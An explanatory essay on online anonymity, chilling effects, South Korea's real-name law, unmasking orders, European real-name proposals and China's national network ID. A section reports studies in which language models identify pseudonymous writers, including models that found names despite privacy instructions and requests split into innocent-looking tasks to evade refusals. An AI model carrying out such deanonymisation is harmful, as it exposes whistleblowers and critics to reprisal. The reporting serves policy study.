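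Penney could not have a true control group because the news reached everybody at once. An article republished by Strategic Study India (2016) suggested that months of stories about surveillance might have distracted people from their earlier curiosity about terrorism. The comparison articles do not rule this out, since someone who had lost interest in terrorism might still look up a port authority. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint.

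Whether the effect lasted is less certain. Monthly views went from rising slowly to falling slowly if the Hamas figures are excluded, but the trend did not change significantly if they are included. Earlier research found a drop of about 5% in Google searches for suspicious-looking terms, which faded after a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Fear probably kept some readers away from these Wikipedia articles for a while, but the figures are weak evidence of a permanent change. They also concern reading, which is less risky than accusing a mayor.

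In the experiment behind *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University showed people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State and examined how reminders of government monitoring affected their willingness to give an opinion. She was testing the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet and so make their view look rarer than it is. Participants who thought surveillance was justified followed this pattern when they knew they might be watched. Those who merely tolerated surveillance followed it less strongly, according to Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*.

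The experiment covered one topic and recorded what people said they would do. It was also small for a study that divides people by their attitudes, with 255 participants according to Elektor Magazine or 224 according to Social Science Space (2016). If the result holds, though, surveillance and fake crowds may make each other worse. Two hundred invented residents could persuade the mayor's critics that they are outnumbered, and people who felt outnumbered were the ones who said they would speak up less when reminded that the government might be watching.

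The total amount of speech may be a poor measure of a chilling effect, since a forum could stay busy while minority opinions become rarer. In Princeton CITP's *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, Penney observes that even experts tend to assume surveillance would produce widespread silence and conformity. But a theory that predicts a quiet loss of some opinions is harder to disprove, and in a later study, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney acknowledges significant gaps in the evidence.

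### When the name gets out

The evidence for the penalties is firmer. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Saudi aid worker, ran an anonymous satirical account on Twitter. Saudi authorities detained him in 2018, and a court sentenced him in 2021 to 20 years in prison. His family believes that Saudi agents working inside Twitter exposed him. An American jury convicted one former Twitter employee in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, and prosecutors accused another, who had fled, of looking up thousands of accounts. Twitter did not require real names, but the contact details it held could be enough to identify a user. The Chinese state has prosecuted people for what they post, and it can identify them without infiltrating a platform.

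In a democracy, the danger may come from someone other than the government. María Elizabeth Macías Castro reported on organised crime in the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo under the pseudonym "La NenaDLaredo". She was murdered in 2011, and her killers left a note beside her body that mentioned the pseudonym and gave her posts as the reason, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

The penalty in the United States is more often a lost job. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, campaigners collected posts that criticised him or celebrated his death and contacted the writers' employers. Reuters counted more than 600 people whose employers fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined them. Many had posted under their own names. Some had welcomed the killing, which an employer might reasonably object to, but others had only criticised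 Kirk's views. The constitutional right that McIntyre's executor won restrains governments, so it does little to protect someone whose private employer identifies her.

These cases show how large *L* can be, but they reveal little about *p*. Nobody has a reliable count of how many pseudonymous critics are identified each year, or how many write for decades without trouble.

### What anonymity costs other people

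Protecting every speaker's anonymity can reduce the number of people who speak, because it also protects those who send threats and insults. Such abuse can silence people in the same way as surveillance, by making them fear the consequences of speaking. Amnesty International polled 4,000 women in eight countries in 2017, and about a third of those who had experienced online abuse said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The poll did not establish whether the abusers were anonymous, but a woman who cannot identify the person threatening her also cannot tell whether he lives nearby, and she may struggle to take him to court.

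Whether anonymity makes people hostile in the first place is less clear. Bor and Petersen (2022), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested the popular idea that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation and that people behave worse when they cannot see each other. They considered whether the internet might change how people behave, attract hostile people to political discussion, or distort how hostile a discussion seems. Their eight studies had 8,434 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?*. They found little sign that going online changes people. Those who were hostile online were also hostile offline, but many more people could see their hostility online.

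This is good evidence against the belief that going online turns polite people into bullies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of anonymity, because the main comparison was between online and offline discussion, not between anonymous and named accounts.

A closer test came from the news site HuffPost, which changed its commenting rules twice in 2013 and 2014. It first let people easily open accounts under any name, then required a verified account behind each pseudonym, and finally moved comments to Facebook, where most people use their real names. Alfred Moore and colleagues analysed about 45 million comments and found the most complex reasoning in the middle period. The site was also changing in other ways, and complex reasoning is not necessarily civil. Even so, the result suggests that an identity that is hard to replace helps, whether or not it is a legal name.

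Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found more reported hostility in less equal and less democratic societies. A survey of this kind cannot show what causes the difference, but a government that blames online abuse on anonymity may be overlooking inequality or a lack of democracy in its own country. Pseudonymous critics often have the most reason to fear such governments.

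Anonymity's clearer drawback is that it helps people avoid consequences. If a forum bans somebody for harassing Lamplighter, he can return that afternoon under a new name. The ban has more effect if his new account has to start without a reputation, and more still if he can't open a new account at all. The forum can impose either restriction without publishing his name.

Concealed sponsors do a different kind of damage, because their messages can be polite. A resident who reads a calm defence of the paving contract would judge it differently if she knew the paving company had paid for it. The Supreme Court's point that readers learn little from an unfamiliar name does not apply here, since she would learn a great deal from the company's name. But the name on the account may not reveal the sponsor. The Russian-run research centre in Latin America employed real people who apparently did not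 know whom they were working for.

Requiring people to disclose political spending addresses this problem more directly than requiring them to sign what they publish. Scalia thought the Court was inconsistent to accept spending disclosure but reject a requirement to sign leaflets. The federal disclosure law it had upheld required quarterly reports of whom a spender had paid, how much, and in support of which candidate, which he considered far more onerous than signing a leaflet. But disclosure rules may cover less activity than they used to, because they usually apply only above a spending threshold, and an operator who once had to pay fifty writers can now pay for a subscription to a language model.

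### How language models see through a pseudonym

Kaye warned in 2015 that governments and others with the right expertise could easily identify the person behind a pseudonym. Most people could ignore the warning because nobody would spend hours of skilled work identifying them, but with language models that work now takes little effort.

Lamplighter could once keep people from linking her shifts, street and diagnosis by using a different name on each site. A language model can now compare years of posts from several sites, using such details and habits of phrasing to identify whether the same person probably wrote them or whether they match someone's public profile. Older automated methods mostly needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but a language model can use ordinary conversation.

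In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They took the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their system correctly identified about two-thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The system also identified at least nine of 125 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed.

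The Hacker News users were easier targets than Lamplighter would be because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link an account to their CV are not trying very hard to hide. The system also tried the harder task of matching accounts from separate film communities on Reddit. It found under 3% of the pairs when the researchers set the threshold so that 99% of its matches would be correct. They nonetheless conclude that pseudonymity no longer provides meaningful protection online. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that it poorly protects people who reveal a lot about themselves.

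Later work found the same wide variation. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews around facts about real people, and the best AI models named the right person in nearly half. In 1,250 genuine interviews, they could verify matches for only 43 people, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because they had no list of correct answers to check against. But the artificial interviews drew on people who had publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and most people leave less to find online.

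Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. Wen and Li tried it on a sample of interviews in which models had already identified the person, and at least one model still did so in 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but a whistleblower who changes the facts also weakens her accusation. Instructing a model to respect privacy made it name people much less often. But in more than a third of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching.

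Disguising one's writing style may not protect anonymity either. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied people who send questions to a chatbot through a service that hides who they are. An AI company that held their earlier, identified conversations could link at least one new conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a small group of programmers, but for at most about 10% of users in a much larger general group. Tools that rewrote the text made almost no difference.

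At those settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who were not in the company's records. Suppose 1,000 known users and 10,000 strangers used the service. The company might correctly recognise 100 of the known users while wrongly matching as many as 1,000 strangers. A careful investigator would discard such weak evidence, but a vindictive one might use it, and people would then have to fear punishment for things they never wrote.

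Lamplighter is much easier to identify among a few people than across the whole internet. The mayor can start with the five employees who received the memo and compare her posts with years of their emails.

### Whether leaving the rules alone preserves anonymity

The deanonymisation studies suggest that a country cannot keep online anonymity as it is just by rejecting new identity checks. When Lamplighter wrote her early posts, a patient enemy would have needed several days to link them to her. Those posts are still online, other people may have copied them, and each new model can be used to analyse them again, so her anonymity can weaken even if neither the law nor her behaviour changes.

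A compulsory register can still do harm even if a model can already guess who an anonymous writer is. A mayor who uses a model gets only a suspicion, which may be wrong and depends on what the writer has revealed. With a register, anyone who has access can look up a record of who she is, however careful she has been. A personhood credential wouldn't solve the problem either, because what she writes could still reveal her street and her shifts.

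If *p* will rise whatever governments do, reducing *L* becomes more important, for instance through laws that stop employers from punishing staff who report corruption. Platforms can also make mass identification harder. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly outsiders can collect posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. They are pessimistic about relying on AI companies to refuse requests to identify people, because the work can be split into tasks that look innocent. But limits on collecting posts would also hinder the researchers who look for AI swarms.

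## Real-name and unmasking laws in democracies

South Korea went further than any other democracy in making people identify themselves before posting online. It started with election forums in 2005, extended the rule to large websites in 2007, and dropped most of it in 2012 after a huge data breach and losing in court. There is a lot of evidence on the law, but most of it concerns swearing and little concerns organised manipulation.

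### How South Korea's law worked

Supporters who organised online helped their candidate win South Korea's 2002 presidential election, and rumours about the candidates spread in the same places. Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, describe how the National Assembly responded in 2005 with a law that let only verified users post on election-related forums. In July 2007 it extended the rule to the 37 sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 it lowered the threshold to 100,000, which covered 153 sites. Both main parties supported the broader law after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, according to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

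To register, a user entered her name and her resident registration number, a 13-digit identifier that the state assigns to each citizen and that banks and employers also used. The site checked that the two matched. She could then post under a nickname, so readers did not see her name, but she could still be traced.

A user who was traced could face up to three years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $20,000, for online libel. Korean law can treat even a true statement as defamation unless it serves the public interest. In January 2009 prosecutors arrested Park Dae-sung, who had written popular economic forecasts on the portal Daum as "Minerva", and accused him of spreading false information about the government's currency policy. A court acquitted him in April, after he had spent more than three months in custody. Other pseudonymous critics could see that they might be jailed for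 months even if they were later acquitted.

### Whether people became politer

Cho and Kim compared a large portal's political forum, where people posted under nicknames, with a newspaper's political forum, which had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect in July 2007, and over the matching dates in 2006, when nothing had changed.

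| Forum | Year | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 (law) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames | 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 2007 (law) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names | 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell by more than a quarter in 2007, after rising over the same weeks of 2006. The share barely moved on the real-name forum, where the law changed little for users. This fits what one would expect if the law had worked, but swearing on the real-name forum had fallen by 1.7 percentage points in 2006 without any law, more than the 2007 fall on the nickname forum. The share of posts with swear words evidently varies a good deal with the political news.

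Most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new in July 2007. The study therefore can't show what happens when a site identifies its users for the first time, though it may show how users react when heavy publicity about a law reminds them that the site can already identify them.

The results for individual users also fit poorly with the overall fall. In the forum totals, the heaviest posters accounted for most of the improvement. But when Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn in the month before the law, they reported that heavy posters became more likely to swear again. That increase is probably an artefact, because the calculation compares heavy posters in 2007 with the average of all users in 2006, and people who post every day have many more chances to swear. The overall rate of repeat swearing is more informative.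 About 32% of the people who swore just before the law swore again within a month of it, against 30% in 2006, so there is little sign that the law stopped these people from swearing. The forum may have become politer because different people were posting, or because the same people swore in fewer of their posts.

Critics of the law usually cite a much smaller number. Poynter (2012), citing TechCrunch, reported that a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found only a 0.9% fall in malicious comments. Korean press reports from 2011 put malicious comments at 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008, a fall of 0.9 percentage points, or about one malicious comment in fifteen. The result is therefore closer to Cho and Kim's than it first appears, although they counted swear words on one political board rather than malicious comments.

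A later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015), found more abuse on sites that verified their users. It examined 13,219 political comments on 26 sites from the April 2012 general election, when the government had already announced that it would drop the law and many news sites had stopped enforcing it. On the sites that still verified people, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the others. However, only five sites were still verifying, and people who posted ten or more times wrote nearly half the comments there, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much people wrote, but this can't rule out that those five sites simply had angrier readers. The result is poor evidence that verification causes abuse, but it makes it hard to believe that verification greatly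 reduces it.

Commenters who logged in through a social media profile, which readers could click on, wrote abuse in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% for everyone else. They had chosen to show their profiles, so they may have been politer to begin with. Still, someone about to insult a stranger plausibly worries more about what friends will think than about an ID number in a portal's database.

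#### Whether people stopped posting

The evidence on lost participation is more limited. Lyou (2013), in *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, counted comments on Daum and found a clear drop soon after the law, then an apparently lasting decline. On the nickname forum in Cho and Kim's data, 31% of the people who posted in the month before the law came back the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. On the real-name forum, the share who came back rose from 43% to 54%. This is consistent with the law driving away some people who valued their nicknames.

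But posts on the nickname forum more than doubled over the following six months, which included a presidential election. Neither study could establish whether the people who left were trolls or municipal workers with something to report. Choi, Choi and Lee (2012), in *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea*, judged from a survey that the policy was a partial success and had kept public support.

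### The breach and the rulings

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, and stole the details of about 35 million users in a country of about 50 million people. The records included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. The real-name law gave every large site a reason to keep checking registration numbers, which people could not easily change, but it did not cause the whole loss, because the company had its own reasons for collecting these details. Recent leaks of identity documents have revived the same worry about age checks.

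Stolen details also undermine the check. Matching a name to a number proves only that the person registering knows both, so someone with a list of other people's details could register as each of them.

The government announced in December 2011 that it would abandon the law, and all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to strike it down in August 2012. Lee reported that the court found no proof that the law had reduced libel or false rumours, and held that fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent. Meanwhile, popular commentators and critics of the government had moved to foreign services such as Google and Twitter. Google had disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube in 2009 to avoid checking identities, but users could get round this by changing their country setting. The law thus put Korean companies at a disadvantage without covering everything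 Koreans read.

The verification requirement for election campaigns lasted longer. News sites still had to verify anyone who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate and delete posts without a verification mark, or pay a fine. The National Election Commission could demand the verification records. The court upheld this system in 2015 but reversed itself in January 2021, in a decision summarised in Election Judgments' *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). The majority reasoned that people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation when political speech mattered most. It added that the authorities could already find people who broke election law, so verifying everyone beforehand treated most voters as potential criminals.

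Three justices dissented, and their argument came closest to addressing fake crowds. They argued that intense competition during a campaign invites attempts to manipulate public opinion, and that false posts on a well-known news site can spread faster than discussion can correct them. They considered the chilling effect limited because readers saw only a verification mark, the rule applied for a few weeks, and the records went to an independent commission. But they offered no evidence that verification had stopped any manipulation, and by 2021 South Korea had already had two large cases of manipulation.

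### Whether identification stopped organised manipulation

On 11 December 2012, eight days before South Korea's presidential election, opposition politicians gathered outside a flat in Seoul where an officer of the National Intelligence Service was posting comments online. The agency had been promoting the governing party and attacking its critics. An internal inquiry in 2017 found that it had used up to 30 civilian teams with as many as 3,500 members since 2009. The first teams worked on Daum's discussion forum. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Won Sei-hoon, who ran the agency at the time.

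For more than three years, the largest known influence campaign in South Korea operated while the real-name law was in force and used a portal that the law covered. Verification did not hinder the campaign because the agency could recruit real people with real registration numbers. The agency also posted heavily on Twitter, where no Korean check applied. Traceable accounts could still have helped investigators afterwards if they were willing to look, but three days before the vote the police announced that they had found no such comments on the officer's computer.

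The second case came after the law had ended, though some identity checks remained. Naver, the country's largest portal, limited each person to three accounts and generally tied accounts to mobile phones, which Korean carriers register to a named person. From late 2016 to early 2018, the blogger Kim Dong-won, known as "Druking", manipulated the comments beneath Naver's news stories. Members of an online group he led lent him their accounts, and his team built a program, KingCrab, that logged in to the accounts and clicked "agree" or "disagree" to push chosen comments to the top. In one night in January 2018, the group used 614 accounts to promote comments critical of the government. Over the whole operation, it used more than 2,000 accounts and cast tens of millions of votes.

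Kim Dong-won went to prison for three years. The courts also convicted Kim Kyoung-soo, a governor and close ally of President Moon Jae-in, of conspiring with Kim Dong-won to help Moon's side. Naver cut the number of votes and comments allowed per account, and in 2020 it began showing readers every commenter's past comments.

Druking's operation multiplied votes on comments, the same signal that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor distorted with false upvotes in their experiment, so it needed almost no invented people and hardly any writing. Limits on the number of accounts per person still hindered him, because he had to find hundreds of sympathisers willing to hand over their accounts, and each of them was a possible witness. An operator with a language model can invent two hundred residents in an afternoon but must borrow, buy or steal phone contracts or registration numbers for them. This would be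 a serious obstacle for the mayor's nephew but a minor one for an intelligence service.

The Korean cases show that identity checks failed against well-resourced operators with allies in the country, and the state's own operation was the worst example. They do not prove that the checks are useless against fake crowds. A lack of accounts may have stopped smaller campaigns before they started, and nobody would have a record of those.

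### Platforms that ask for real names

Companies have tried milder real-name rules. Facebook tells members to use the name they go by in everyday life. It mostly takes their word, but asks for documents if its systems or another member flags the name. In 2014 one person reported several hundred accounts as fake, many of them belonging to San Francisco drag performers who used their stage names. Facebook locked the account holders out and asked for identification, then apologised. It later required people who report a name to give more detail, and let members explain special circumstances.

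The real-name rule more easily catches people whose real names look fake than operators who use plausible false names, such as a Russian employee posing as an American under an ordinary American name. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook disabled 1.3 billion fake accounts, mostly soon after registration. It caught most of them by detecting automated sign-ups, which would have worked just as well if every member had used a nickname. Facebook still estimated that about 5% of its active accounts were fake.

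Two Germans sued Facebook after it blocked them for using pseudonyms. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook had to let them appear under names of their choice but could ask for their real names when they registered. The judges relied on a German law that required online services to permit anonymous or pseudonymous use where this was feasible and reasonable. Both plaintiffs had joined before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, and the court left open what applied to newer accounts. Like South Korea's law, the ruling let users hide their names from other users but not from the platform, or from a state that could make the platform hand them over.

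HuffPost tried a similar arrangement for about six months from December 2013, apparently with better results. Commenters used pseudonyms but verified themselves through a Facebook account. Moore and colleagues looked for signs of complex reasoning, such as giving causes and qualifying claims. These signs became markedly more common when the period began and fell back only partway when it ended.

Verification probably worked better at HuffPost than in Korea partly because it stopped banned HuffPost users from opening new accounts within minutes, whereas most large Korean sites had checked identities for years before the law. HuffPost's system was also not backed by a government. But people who refused to verify themselves left, and the later move to Facebook changed the audience as well as the names, so the improvement may be due as much to a change in who commented as to better behavior.

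Disqus, which runs comment sections for other sites, reported a similar ranking. According to Poynter, it found that people with pseudonyms wrote the best comments and anonymous visitors wrote worse ones. Only 4% of its commenters used an identity verified by Facebook. Disqus had an interest in the finding because it sold a service built on pseudonyms. In the same article, an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* reported much better behaviour under Facebook names. Neither comparison controlled for who chose which system.

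### Unmasking one account at a time

A state can order a platform to identify an account holder after someone complains, instead of requiring every user to be identified in advance. In July 2026 the government of Victoria, Australia, proposed this approach for online hate in the Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Prevent Hate And Keep Kids Safe* (2026). A person who had suffered vilification would complain to the state's civil and administrative tribunal, which could then issue a "demasking order" requiring the social media company to reveal who held the account.

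Victims of anonymous online hate currently depend on the platform to act, and it may only impose a short ban, as Dana McKay explains in RMIT's *Victoria’s proposed new laws can help minimise anonymous online hate*. Platforms have said that they give users' details only to law enforcement. An order requiring them to disclose those details would therefore help a victim who cannot bring a claim because she does not know who was responsible.

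The effect on critics depends on which complaints qualify. Victoria's vilification rules protect people attacked for characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation, according to the legal information service AustLII. An accusation that the mayor steered a paving contract to a relative would not normally qualify. But Marilyn Bromberg, a law professor Wilson quotes in *New laws to force tech giants to unmask online trolls*, wanted the powers to cover defamation and cyberbullying as well. If they covered defamation, the mayor could ask for Lamplighter's name. He might not need to win the lawsuit, since he could sack her once he knew who she was.

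American courts have dealt with this problem for longer. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out steps that a company must complete before it can unmask its online critics:

1. It tries to notify the anonymous speaker and gives her time to respond.
2. It identifies the exact statements it objects to.
3. It produces enough evidence to support every element of its claim.
4. The court weighs the strength of that case, and the need for the name, against the speaker's right to anonymity.

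Under these rules, the mayor would have to produce evidence that the accusation was false before learning who made it. The Victorian announcement described no comparable test, but it left the details to consultation with the tribunal and the courts, and a good law could have included such a test.

The main advantage of unmasking orders over a register is that they leave most people anonymous. But they reveal only what the platform knows. If that is a disposable email address and the internet address of a rented server, the order fails to identify the user, and each failure strengthens the case for making platforms collect identity documents from everybody. A complainant facing two hundred invented residents would need two hundred accounts traced, which could take months while the operator opened more. A foreign operator could ignore the tribunal. Orders would probably work best against a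 local person who harasses someone from one account and has not thought much about hiding.

Victoria may never test its plan. When Wilson reported on it, the Labor government was still drafting the law and had four sitting weeks left before the state election. The Coalition opposition supported the effort in principle but reserved judgement on the details and doubted that the law would pass in time. Labor lost power on 28 November, according to Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026), so the plan now depends on the Coalition.

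### New calls to end anonymity in Europe

Some European leaders want to return to verifying every user's identity. In January 2025 Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, proposed linking every social media account to a European digital identity wallet. Like South Korea's law, his plan would have let people use nicknames in public, but it relied on better technology.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has pushed to require real names online. He argues that people who criticise society or the country should do so with an "open visor", according to heise online's *Demolition ball for freedom of speech*. In February, Reuters' *Germany's Merz joins calls for social media limits for children* (2026) reported that he had also complained about AI-generated fake news and films on social media. That month a regional branch of his party, the CDU, argued that identity checks would help protect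 the country from foreign political interference, according to Brussels Signal's *Part of German CDU wants to end online anonymity* (2026). Merz repeated his support for a real-name requirement in September, according to *„Bitte komme mir keiner mit Free Speech“, sagt der Kanzler* (2026) in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit.

Korean experience bears most directly on the claim about foreign interference. Identity checks on every German account would make it harder for a foreign operator to invent Germans in bulk, if platforms enforced the checks and stolen identities were scarce. They would not affect accounts registered in other countries unless those countries ran the same checks or German users saw only verified posts. They would also not affect the most successful recent campaigns, which relied on fake experts, real influencers and articles placed in established media. The Korean studies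 give Merz little reason to expect that the checks would make users much more civil.

Merz's coalition partner, the SPD, opposes a real-name requirement because anonymity protects vulnerable users. No bill existed when Particle.news' *Merz Pushes Internet Real-Name Requirement as CDU Weighs Stricter Youth Rules* summarised the dispute. The 2022 ruling on Facebook would be one legal obstacle, though parliament could change the law it was based on.

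Reuter (2026), in *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie*, objects that a later government would inherit the system. Reuter's example is the far-right AfD, which was close to becoming Germany's strongest party and could use a real-name requirement to secure its hold on power. Supporters can reply that courts and data protection law would restrain such a government. South Korea also had independent courts, but they punished the head of the intelligence service only years after his agency had flooded the country's forums with praise for the government. During that campaign, the government's critics had to register before they could answer.

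## China's identity-linked internet

China made identity checks national policy in December 2012, four months after South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down that country's real-name law. It has added more checks since. Most Chinese accounts still show readers only a nickname, but the state can usually find out who registered them. Under rules in force since 15 July 2025, people can hide their names from platforms by proving their identity to the police instead.

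### Who learns what

Chinese cities began requiring real-name registration for message boards, microblogs and online games in 2009, according to Gong and Qu's analysis for the law firm Bird & Bird, *A Deep Dive into China's Network ID Proposal*. The legislature's Standing Committee extended the requirement nationwide in 2012, and it became statute in the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. Under the current version, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a company may not offer phone service, internet access, posting or messaging to anyone who withholds "true identity information". It must also keep network logs for at least six months and help the police and security agencies with investigations.

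Most platforms comply by asking for a phone number. That is enough because mobile carriers have had to check customers' identity documents since 2010 and scan new customers' faces since December 2019. To identify the person behind a nickname, an investigator can get the number from the platform and the name from the carrier.

In October 2023 the largest platforms, which already displayed each account's province or country, announced they would also publish the legal names of users with more than 500,000 followers. Some popular bloggers said they would stop posting or remove followers to stay under the limit.

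| Layer | What the user provides | What readers see | What the platform learns | What the state can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered phone | Identity document and face scan, to the carrier | Nothing | Nothing yet | Who holds the number |
| Platform account | Usually a phone number, sometimes an ID number or face scan | A nickname | The number, sometimes the name | The name and the posts |
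| Very large account | The same | The legal name | The legal name | The name and the posts |
| National network identity | Identity document, face scan and phone number, to the police | A nickname | That the check succeeded | The name and where the person used the service |

### How the national service works

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, issued the rules for the service with five other bodies as *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). If Lamplighter lived in a Chinese city, she would use it as follows:

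1. She downloads the ministry's app, holds her identity card against her phone so that the app can read the chip, scans her face and enters her phone number.
2. The service issues her a network number, a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details, and a network certificate that carries it. Gong and Qu compare the two to an ID number and an ID card.
3. When she opens an account on a platform that has joined, she chooses the national service and confirms who she is with a password, a face scan or a one-time code.
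4. The service tells the platform that she passed. The platform does not receive her name or, according to Gong and Qu, her network number.

Each check works only once, so a thief would gain nothing by copying it, as Zheng Fang of Tsinghua University explains in the Yangcheng Evening News's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026). If another law requires a company to keep identity details, as it does for banks, the service can give the company those details with the user's consent.

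This gives users more privacy from companies. Two platforms that hold the same phone number can match a user's accounts, but they can't if each receives only a confirmation. Every check still passes through the ministry's system, so the ministry could see that the same woman had verified herself on a town forum and on a forum for people with a chronic illness. It would still have to ask each forum which account was hers, but the Cybersecurity Law obliges them to help with investigations. A personhood credential would prevent the ministry from tracing her this way.

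The rules allow the service to collect only the data it needs for authentication. It may not use that data for anything else without separate consent, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise, and it need not notify users where the law requires secrecy.

#### How many people use it

By May 2025, before the rules took effect, the service had issued 6 million identities and carried out 12.5 million authentications, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). The ministry's first-anniversary review, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), put the totals in July 2026 at 40 million identities and 280 million authentications, across more than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites. WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin accept the service.

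Despite this rapid growth, fewer than 4% of China's roughly 1.1 billion internet users had an identity. Each identity had been used for an average of only seven authentications since the pilot began in 2023. Days earlier, Beijing Daily's *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026) had reported that the ministry counted 120 million "anonymous" authentications. If that figure and the total cover the same period, more than half of the checks may have passed some personal details to the company, though neither source explains the gap.

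### What is voluntary

People in China have to prove their identity to post, but they can choose whether to do it through the national service. Platforms and government agencies can also choose whether to join. Companies have obligations under the service only if they join, although *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) calls it mandatory for them. Companies that join may not demand readable identity details from someone who has passed the check, unless another law requires it or the user agrees. They must also give equal service to users who verify their identity in other ways, and agencies must keep other methods available.

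Even so, pressure to use the service is growing. The ministry counts 25 laws, regulations and policy documents that mention it, eight of them from the past year. Wang (2026) reports in *重庆“警快办”升级* that the Chongqing police began accepting it in November 2026 for 38 services, such as replacing an identity card or getting a certificate of no criminal record. The internet regulator's draft law against online abuse (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) would make platforms recheck the identity behind suspicious accounts through the national service "or other means".

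China's national online identity service is formally voluntary, but an agency can reduce the alternatives in practice. In August 2024, Anhui province's government app removed its login through the payment company Alipay, leaving users with the national service or an electronic social security card. After press coverage that day, the app's operators promised to restore the quick login after an upgrade.

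### Moving personal data from companies to the police

Officials justify the service by arguing that companies hold too much personal data and protect it badly. In 2020 hackers obtained the details of more than 500 million users through Weibo, according to the China Media Project, a research group. The Ministry of Public Security (2026) reported more than 4,100 criminal cases involving personal data in the first eight and a half months of 2026. Lemos reports that Lin Wei, a university president, has claimed that the first 67 apps and sites to adopt the service collected 89% less personal information, though the article making the claim reportedly came from the ministry.

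The ministry's examples suggest that the service would prevent only part of this crime. In Chengdu, property industry employees sold records of who owned which homes. In Wenzhou, insiders combined an online shop's orders with a delivery company's data and sold the results. Shops would still need customers' addresses to deliver parcels, even if those customers logged in through the service.

Centralising the data also creates a more valuable target for hackers. Gong and Qu point out that the service holds face scans and identity documents, which are much more sensitive than the phone numbers most platforms collect. Hackers stole data from Shanghai's police database in 2022. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Lemos that the government is "just switching the holder of data", but added that many citizens see the state as their protector against hackers and marketers.

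The activist network Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 are more worried about the state itself. In *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), their analysis of the draft rules, they warn that the service gives the government access to a user's "entire digital trail". This is overstated, since an authentication shows where somebody logged in but not what she read or wrote. But the police could use a list of the services where a dissident has accounts to work out which companies to ask for the rest.

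At present, somebody banned from Weibo can still use other platforms. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 also warn that if the national service replaced every other login, the state could shut that person out of all of them at once by revoking one certificate. They compare this to the health codes of the Covid-19 pandemic, which let officials restrict a person's movements by changing a status on her phone.

This has not happened, and under the current rules it could not happen fully because other logins remain. But the rules contain no article on revocation, so they give no grounds for it and no route of appeal. The authorities may get a similar power sooner through a draft cybercrime law published in January. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the draft would let the police blacklist people from basic services, such as opening a SIM card, with no clear way off the list. Most accounts already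 depend on a phone number, so someone who lost hers could be locked out of much of the internet even if she had never applied for a network identity.

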